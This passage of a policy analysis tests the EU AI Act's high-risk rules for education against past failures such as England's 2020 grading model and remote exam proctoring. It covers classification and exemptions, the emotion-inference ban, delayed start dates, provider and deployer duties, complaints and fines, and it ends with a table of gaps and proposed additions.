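Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and point 3 covers education. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Point 3 | Use | High-risk example | Example outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions or courses | Software that evaluates applications and transcripts | A chatbot that explains admission requirements |
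| (b) | Evaluating what people have learned | Software that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final result | A pronunciation tool for students to practise with |
| (c) | Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes | A tool that suggests courses to students based on their interests |
| (d) | Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests | Proctoring software that uses face recognition and keystroke analysis | A plagiarism checker for homework |

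The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 June. It was still a draft in early December. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples may therefore change, although regulators are likely to start from them.

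If the 2020 grading model did count as AI, it would fall under (b), because the European Commission ties evaluating learning to final grades and qualifications, which the model produced. Ofqual could have objected that evaluating learning means appraising a student's knowledge and skills, and that its model appraised nobody's work. But it would be perverse to exclude a grading system from the list because it ignored what students knew.

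Software that only helps students practise is not on the list, but a learning assistant is if teachers are supposed to use its reports for end-of-year grades. A general chatbot that a lecturer uses to grade exam scripts is harder to classify, because its developer never intended that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, an institution that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, and few lecturers are likely to know this.

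Remote proctoring falls under (d), whether the software analyses the exam live or afterwards. But (d) covers only supervised tests, so it excludes software that checks essays for plagiarism after students hand them in. A student accused of cheating on an essay may face the same penalties as one accused of cheating in an exam, with less protection from the Act.

It is also unclear whether point (d) covers licensing exams, because it refers to tests "in the context of or within" educational and vocational training institutions. The Commission reads that broadly, to include private and adult education, but all its proctoring examples involve such an institution. A body that only examines people, as the State Bar of California does, might argue that it is not one. That argument would be harder for ACCA, which awards a vocational qualification. The final guidelines should settle the question,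 because licensing bodies make some of the most serious decisions that rely on proctoring.

### Does the exemption apply?

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the course applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
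- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents.

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies, and nobody separately assesses how much harm the system could do. A university should therefore ask to see the provider's reasoning in writing.

The vendors' argument that people make the decisions does not work here. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, and a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part.

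Software that only flags recordings doesn't meet any of the four conditions either. Improving finished work and checking past decisions apply only after a person has assessed the candidate, but the software flags people before anyone has assessed them. Ranking recordings by suspicion is a value judgement, which the Commission doesn't accept as a narrow procedural task. A preparatory tool can give the reviewer general information, such as the exam rules, but not an evaluation of the particular candidate.

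A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. Proctorio's suspicion level fits this definition well.

Two of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with this reasoning. In one, a human proctor sees a student looking away from the screen, suspects cheating, and asks an AI system to check. The system analyses typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt the system as an improvement on work the proctor had already completed.

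But the report evaluates a particular candidate, which the Commission elsewhere calls decisive, and it looks like profiling too. Duolingo's experiments showed that proctors readily accept false alerts, and they may find it even harder to dismiss a report that confirms their own hunch. The Commission should drop the example, which a vendor could also exploit by requiring a proctor to click "suspicious" before the software runs its usual analysis.

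The other example is an identity check that compares a candidate's face with the registered photograph. The Commission would exempt it as a procedural task if a human proctor decides whether the candidate can proceed. Examplify's check would not qualify, because candidates had to pass the first match to start the exam. A check that is part of a larger proctoring system would not qualify either if the combined output materially influences the decision about the candidate.

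The exemption would not have covered Ofqual's model, even if the model had been an AI system. The Commission exempts a system that refines finished human work only if the refinement leaves the person's rights and position unchanged, and Ofqual's model changed about 41% of teachers' finished A-level estimates. The Commission does exempt a simple calculator that averages a student's own marks using fixed weights.

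It would also exempt a tool that spots anomalies in teachers' grading and leaves a person to investigate them. This is close to the untried option of sending implausible estimates back to schools. The tool would have to examine the grades and not the teachers, because in a similar example about recruiters, the Commission treats evaluating their personal characteristics as profiling.

### Is the use banned as emotion inference?

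Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and no safeguard makes such a system legal.

The Commission's separate guidelines on banned practices, issued that month, deal with exams directly. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary, lists emotion recognition during admission tests as a banned example. According to EPALE, an EU platform for adult education, this includes software that looks for anxiety or emotional arousal. A university may still use eye tracking to detect unauthorised material in an online exam, as long as the software does not infer emotions.

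Software may record that a candidate looked down to the left 40 times, but it may not turn those eye movements into a stress score. Buyers should ask the vendor for a full list of what the product calculates, including anything examiners don't normally see. Eye tracking that doesn't infer emotions is legal but still high-risk, because it monitors candidates for prohibited behaviour.

According to CMS's summary, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text or detects physical states such as pain or fatigue. The ban also gives nervous candidates little protection, because software can lawfully flag the same fidgeting that an illegal anxiety detector would pick up.

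### When the duties start

The duties for educational systems on the list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new date for education as 2 December 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

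Systems already on the market get more lenient treatment under Article 111:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First sold or used in the EU on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| On the market before then, with no significant change to its design | Not at all, unless public authorities are its intended users |
| On the market before then, with a significant design change afterwards | From the change |
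| On the market before then and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The cut-off applies to the model of a product, not to each copy. A vendor that lawfully sold one copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product after that date without taking on the new duties. A private university that signs a contract in 2029 could therefore buy proctoring software that has never had to meet them.

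The rule also discourages vendors from fixing old products. If a vendor's face detection often fails on dark-skinned candidates, replacing it with a better model might count as a significant design change and bring the whole product under the Act, while keeping the faulty one would not. Universities can reduce the problem by writing the Act's main requirements into their vendor contracts now.

It is also unclear which universities count as public authorities. The Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where Robin Pocornie studied, receives public money but is legally a private foundation. A university in that position should plan for 2030 unless its national regulator advises otherwise.

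None of these delays affects the ban on emotion inference, which covers old and new systems alike.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

No British law classifies educational systems as high-risk the way Annex III does. Exam bodies and universities in the UK instead follow data-protection law on automated decisions, the Equality Act 2010 and, for school qualifications, Ofqual's rules. The AI Act can still apply to British and American companies, because it covers providers that sell systems in the EU wherever they are based (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Proctorio, an American company, is therefore a provider under the Act when it sells its software to a Dutch university.

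Colorado's 2024 AI law was the closest American equivalent. It covered systems that are a substantial factor in decisions in several areas, including access to education. The legislature tried to amend it in August 2025, could not agree, and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow more time. Colleges in the state should check the law's current text and start date. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025.

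California's privacy rules regulate automated decisions, and businesses must comply with those provisions from January 2027. The provisions cover admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions, but they apply only to businesses, which excludes public universities and most non-profit ones. They also apply only where technology replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. Proctoring software that flags recordings for a person to judge would probably fall outside these rules, although it is high-risk in the EU.

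## Checking the high-risk requirements against the failures

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's high-risk duties in their current form. Most of them fall on the provider, who must meet them before anyone uses the system. If these duties had applied in 2020 to both the grading model and remote proctoring, the proctoring vendor would have been a provider and the university or licensing body a deployer. In England, Ofqual designed the grading model and the exam boards ran it, so Ofqual would probably have been the provider and the boards the deployers.

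### Who checks the provider

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For educational systems, Article 43 lets the provider do this alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management, compares its documentation with the requirements and reviews its design process. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessment if no official standards exist for them, but educational systems don't, even while their standards are missing.

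Ofqual effectively assessed itself in 2020. It ran serious tests and found no evidence of bias, but called its approach "proven" not to disadvantage any group, which the tests could not support. A proctoring company has more reason to judge itself leniently than Ofqual, which had no product to sell and answered to Parliament. Some companies do publish unfavourable results, as Duolingo's researchers did when its proctors upheld half of the researchers' fake alerts, but the Act would not have required that experiment.

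The case for self-assessment is that there may not be enough qualified outside assessors. Article 43 requires the Commission to consider their capacity before making outside assessment compulsory for more systems. The Commission could still make it compulsory for education without a new law, by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

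The Act's emergency exemption might have brought more outside scrutiny. Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, to permit a system's use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. A government that had closed its schools might have sought this permission for a grading model. But the authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, so someone other than Ofqual would have had to examine the model.

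### Risk management and accuracy

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and must test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance.

Ofqual did much of this, but its main accuracy test compared eleven candidate models with one another, which identifies the best candidate even if none is good enough. If Ofqual had required in advance that at least 90% of predictions be within one grade in every A-level subject, at schools of all sizes, 14 of the 55 subjects would have failed, including further mathematics and German. Ofqual would have needed another way to grade them. History would have passed easily, although the model got about a third of history grades wrong.

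The provider chooses both the accuracy measure and the threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no numerical limit on error. The provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer. In England the deployers would have been the exam boards, which had helped to run the tests and already knew the results. Students and ministers could still have had to wait until results day for the figures.

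Vendors of proctoring software would have to change more. Proctorio told US senators that its software makes no determinations about cheating and so cannot make inaccurate ones. Article 15 would require the company to declare how accurate its software's output is, including its flags. The company could still pick a flattering measure, such as the share of faces the software detects in clear photographs. Even a product with California's false flag rate of about 35% might comply if the vendor declared the rate and argued that human review made it acceptable.

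Ofqual knew about the risk to outlier students before results day. Under Article 9, it could have argued that it had considered automatic corrections, found them unreliable and left these cases to appeals. The appeals would have come after universities had started giving places away, but an authority might still have accepted this argument because the article does not set a deadline for such a safeguard to work.

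Article 17 requires a quality management system with procedures for verifying the design and testing the system during development. Good procedures would probably have caught one of Ireland's coding errors, which made the program use students' worst subjects instead of their best. But the provider decides how thorough to be, and the article does not require a second team to write the program independently.

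### Test data and bias

The main flaw in Ofqual's 2019 accuracy test was that it used the order of students' real exam marks instead of teachers' rankings. Article 10 comes closest to addressing this, because it requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative test data and to state what they assume the data measure.

The article also requires the provider to identify gaps in its data and ways to fill them. That could have led Ofqual to test teachers' rankings at a few dozen schools in May, but Ofqual knew about the substitution and thought it harmless. The duty would have worked only if someone with the power to disagree had read the documentation before August.

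Providers must also look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps against them. Ofqual had already compared results by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and special educational needs. The small-class rule could pass this kind of check, because attending a large college is not a characteristic that discrimination law protects. Being much stronger than previous students at the same school isn't protected either. A provider might think to treat both as questions of fundamental rights, but would probably test only the usual groups if it were in a hurry.

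The duty is much more useful against errors linked to skin colour. The data must reflect the setting in which candidates will use the software, so a vendor could not rely on government photographs to test software meant for bedrooms. A vendor that tested its software on realistic webcam recordings of enough dark-skinned people would almost certainly have found the gap in flags that appeared at Louisville.

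The 2026 amendments make it easier to collect data for such tests. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, objects that this could make sensitive data a routine part of AI development. It also questions the safeguard of replacing names with codes, because AI tools can increasingly identify the people in the data. A university can avoid most of this problem by testing the system on paid volunteers and deleting their details afterwards. But Article 4a does not require universities to test for bias.

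### Logs and instructions for the buyer

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. In the Amsterdam case, a record of every candidate's face checks would have given the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights much better evidence.

The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd, so a proctoring vendor must decide which events to record. It could record that a candidate got into the exam but leave out the three failed attempts before that.

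The vendor and the university must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The Amsterdam university waited seven months before dealing with Robin Pocornie's complaint. If it had kept logs for only six months, it would have deleted the evidence about her exams before looking at her complaint.

Article 13 requires the vendor to state, in the information that comes with the product, the system's accuracy, the known conditions that reduce it and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. Under this rule, the Amsterdam university would have received figures it could test instead of Proctorio's general assurances, and the vendor could be fined for omitting the figures.

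The instructions must also help the buyer interpret the output. The vendor cannot say what share of flags will be correct, because that depends on how many candidates cheat. A licensing body would still have to work out that share from the false flag rate and its own estimate of cheating. It would also have to choose sensible settings and rules, since New York accused far fewer candidates than California did with the same company's software.

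### A person who can override the result

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse any output. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

In 2020 the exam boards' officers could decline to sign off results, but had no agreed way to replace one student's grade. Articles 14 and 26 would have required the boards to give someone the power to replace a grade. That power would have been of limited use because ministers wanted the national grade distribution to stay close to that of earlier years.

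Some overrides would still have been possible. If an officer had raised by one grade all 2,500 or so entries that Ofqual's GCSE method flagged as outliers, the share of students at any grade or above could have risen by at most about a third of a percentage point. Ofqual had already allowed the share graded A or above to rise by 2.4 points. An officer who tried to restore all 281,000 lowered A-level entries would have abandoned the model. The Act would therefore have helped exceptional students, but not the much larger number who lost a grade because the overall distribution of grades was fixed.

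The override worked in California, but hundreds of candidates still received violation notices before reviewers dropped their cases. Article 14 does not limit what may happen to candidates between a flag and the final decision.

Duolingo's experiments suggest that Article 14's requirements for human oversight are also too weak. The proctors could reject alerts but still upheld many fake ones, especially against Chinese candidates. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but neither providers nor deployers have to measure how often overseers give in to it, or whether they do so more often with candidates of some nationalities.

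The teacher in Massachusetts who noticed the wrong essay scores could compare each score with the essay. An overseer appointed under the Act might see only the system's output, because Article 14 does not require the system to show the student's work. In England in 2020, the exam boards had no student work to check the grades against.

### The duties of exam boards and universities

Deployers must follow a high-risk system's instructions, monitor it, and tell people when it makes or assists a decision about them. The duty to tell people would not have exposed any of the failures in 2020, because everyone already knew that a model was setting the grades, and candidates who had to install proctoring software knew that it was monitoring them. Deployers do not have to tell candidates how often the software wrongly flags people or how to dispute a flag.

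The duty to suspend a system has more force. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. On 31 July 2020 Cambridge Assessment, which runs the OCR exam board, warned that the model would disadvantage some unusually strong students. If a wrongly lowered grade counts as a risk to fundamental rights, OCR would have had to suspend the model two weeks before results day. That would have left the board without grades for any of its students, so it would have had a strong incentive to conclude that the risk was not serious enough to require suspension.

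Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 requires them to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- who it is likely to affect, and the specific harms it could cause them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

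The Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam would probably have had to do this assessment, even though it is legally a private foundation. An honest assessment of the 2020 grades would have listed lost university places as a harm, but it would not have needed to estimate how many students would lose them, the figure ministers lacked. The exam boards would also have had to describe the appeals process in advance and update the assessment after ministers promised appeals based on mock exam results, but that duty does not bind ministers.

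The deployer then sends the results to the authority, which does not have to approve them. Some companies had wanted to remove these assessments in the 2026 negotiations, and EDRi welcomed their survival. But deployers may now refer to their data-protection assessment where the two overlap, and EDRi worries that some will use this to skip the rest of the assessment. That worry is justified for proctoring, because a data-protection assessment will probably cover the recordings and how long the university keeps them, but could easily omit the stress of a student who has to sit still for three hours.

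### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 allows anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article sets no deadline and does not require a decision on the complainant's own case. If a system met all the requirements but gave a student the wrong grade, the student would have no breach to report.

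Even if the authority found a breach, it could give the provider up to 15 working days to fix it. In 2020, that was as long as the entire period between A-level results day and the last date for meeting a university offer.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). For the top-ranked student at a school with no recent A*s, an honest explanation might have read: "Your teachers ranked you first and estimated an A*. No student at your school had achieved an A* in this subject in three years, so the model gave you an A. Nobody at the exam board looked at your work." This explanation would have been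 clear and meaningful, but it would not have changed the student's grade.

Opinions differ on how useful this right is. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but expects it to have limited effect, because the GDPR already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) defends it because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must give people enough information to challenge the decision effectively.

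Article 86 probably matters most for proctoring. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision using the software's output. A student accused after a flag could ask what the software had detected and how much its output had counted in the decision. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer, so it might arrive after the hearing. The Dartmouth students had less than 48 hours to respond.

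### Whether the aim is sound

The Act's requirements start from the system's intended purpose. The Act bans a few purposes, such as inferring students' emotions, but no article requires anyone to justify a high-risk system's purpose or to consider doing without the system.

This was the most serious gap in 2020. Ofqual could have recorded the minister's target for national results as part of the model's purpose and shown that the model met it very well. Article 9 also requires providers to address only risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, and Ofqual could not have avoided a minister's instruction by changing the model's design.

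The GDPR helps universities a little more, because its impact assessment requires them to consider whether processing personal data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose. A university that took this seriously would have to compare remote proctoring with an open-book exam or an exam on campus. But the comparison is about personal data, so it might not include the harm a false accusation does to an honest candidate.

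### Registration, outside powers and fines

The Act would also have created some checks that did not exist in 2020. Providers must register high-risk educational systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Researchers in the United States had to check 180 law schools' websites to find out which exam software the schools used. In the EU, they could look up much of this for public institutions in the database. Providers that exempt their own systems must register too, but, as EDRi points out, under the 2026 amendments they no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

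Article 77 would have helped the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in the Amsterdam case. It allows national bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain a provider's documentation and, if that is not enough, to ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. A properly designed test would probably have been better evidence than the log of Pocornie's 15 exams.

Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies must ask the authority for the documents, which EDRi expects to cause delays. But the authority must cooperate, and the Institute took ten months between its interim and final rulings, so better evidence would have justified a short delay.

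Under Article 82, an authority must also order measures to remove the risk when a system meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights. This is the Act's best protection against a model like Ofqual's, which was reasonably well tested but produced thousands of unfair results. The authority would need to know about the problem before results day and be willing to confront ministers.

A provider that breaks its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a small vendor with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Deployers that neglect their duties under Article 26 can face the same fines, but each country decides how far to fine public bodies. Article 99 doesn't apply these fines to breaches of the fundamental rights assessment or the right to an explanation,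 so penalties for those depend on national rules.

### The unfinished standards

The Act relies on European standards to turn general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy into specific instructions. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and bias, which matter most for the failures of 2020, are still in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

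The logging standard went out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. The standard applies across sectors, so it is unlikely to specify what a proctoring vendor should record about a failed face check. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard on risk, was also out for consultation that month.

To save time, the standards bodies have decided to skip the final vote on a draft if its consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure and says that comments from the consultation will go into the next version. A draft might therefore be published unchanged even if an exam board found a serious problem in it. CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned that the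 faster process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

After a standard is adopted, the Commission reviews it against the Act. The Commission must then publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal before the law presumes that a provider following it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The drafting has also drawn a complaint about transparency. The complainant had asked the Commission about the rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

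The European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk duties so that standards and support would be ready, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Before the vote, EDRi had urged members to reject the amendments, arguing that timely guidance and better-funded authorities would have dealt with the problem without delaying people's protection. Vendors could fairly complain that nobody had told them in detail how to comply. But standards cannot add a deadline to Article 86 or make a minister justify a target, so finishing them would leave the largest gaps open.

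### Failures, duties and additions

The results in the table assume that providers and deployers apply the duties honestly. Exam bodies and universities can make most of the additions through their own rules and contracts, without waiting for the law to change.

| Failure | Closest duty | Result | Addition that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aims for the 2020 grades conflicted | None | Missed | Ministers publish the aims and work through the conflicts with numbers before anyone designs a system |
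| Ofqual's accuracy test assumed perfect rankings | Article 10, representative test data | Partly caught | An outside assessor reads the test plan and can require a new test |
| The public saw the accuracy figures only on results day | Articles 13 and 15 | Missed | The provider publishes test results as soon as they are ready |
| Nobody knew how many students would lose university places | Article 27, specific harms | Partly caught | The assessment estimates how many people will be harmed |
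| The small-class rule favoured independent schools | Article 10, bias | Missed | Tests compare types of institution as well as protected groups |
| Strong students lost grades because of their school's record | Articles 9 and 14 | Partly caught | A person reviews doubtful grades, with the school's evidence, before release |
| Students could not get a grade corrected before universities filled places | Articles 85 and 86 | Missed | The appeals body must decide before others rely on the result |
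| Ministers promised mock appeals before any rules existed | Article 27, complaint arrangements | Partly caught | Nobody announces a remedy until schools have tried out its rules |
| Ireland's program used the wrong subjects | Article 17, design verification | Partly caught | A second team writes its own program |
| Software flagged more than a third of California's online candidates | Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Partly caught | The buyer sets a maximum false flag rate and tests it with its own settings |
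| Respondus often lost sight of students with darker skin | Article 10, bias and realistic test data | Caught | An independent tester repeats the vendor's test |
| The Amsterdam university could not readily compare candidates | Articles 12, 26 and 77 | Caught | Logs include failed checks, and the university keeps them until complaints are settled |
| Duolingo's proctors upheld more false alerts for some nationalities | Articles 14 and 26 | Partly caught | The deployer plants fake alerts and compares groups |
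| Dartmouth mistook automatic activity for cheating | None, since the logs were not AI | Missed | The university tests any digital evidence before using it in an accusation |
| A computer mis-scored essays in Massachusetts | Articles 14 and 26 | Partly caught | Teachers see the scores beside the essays before results are final |
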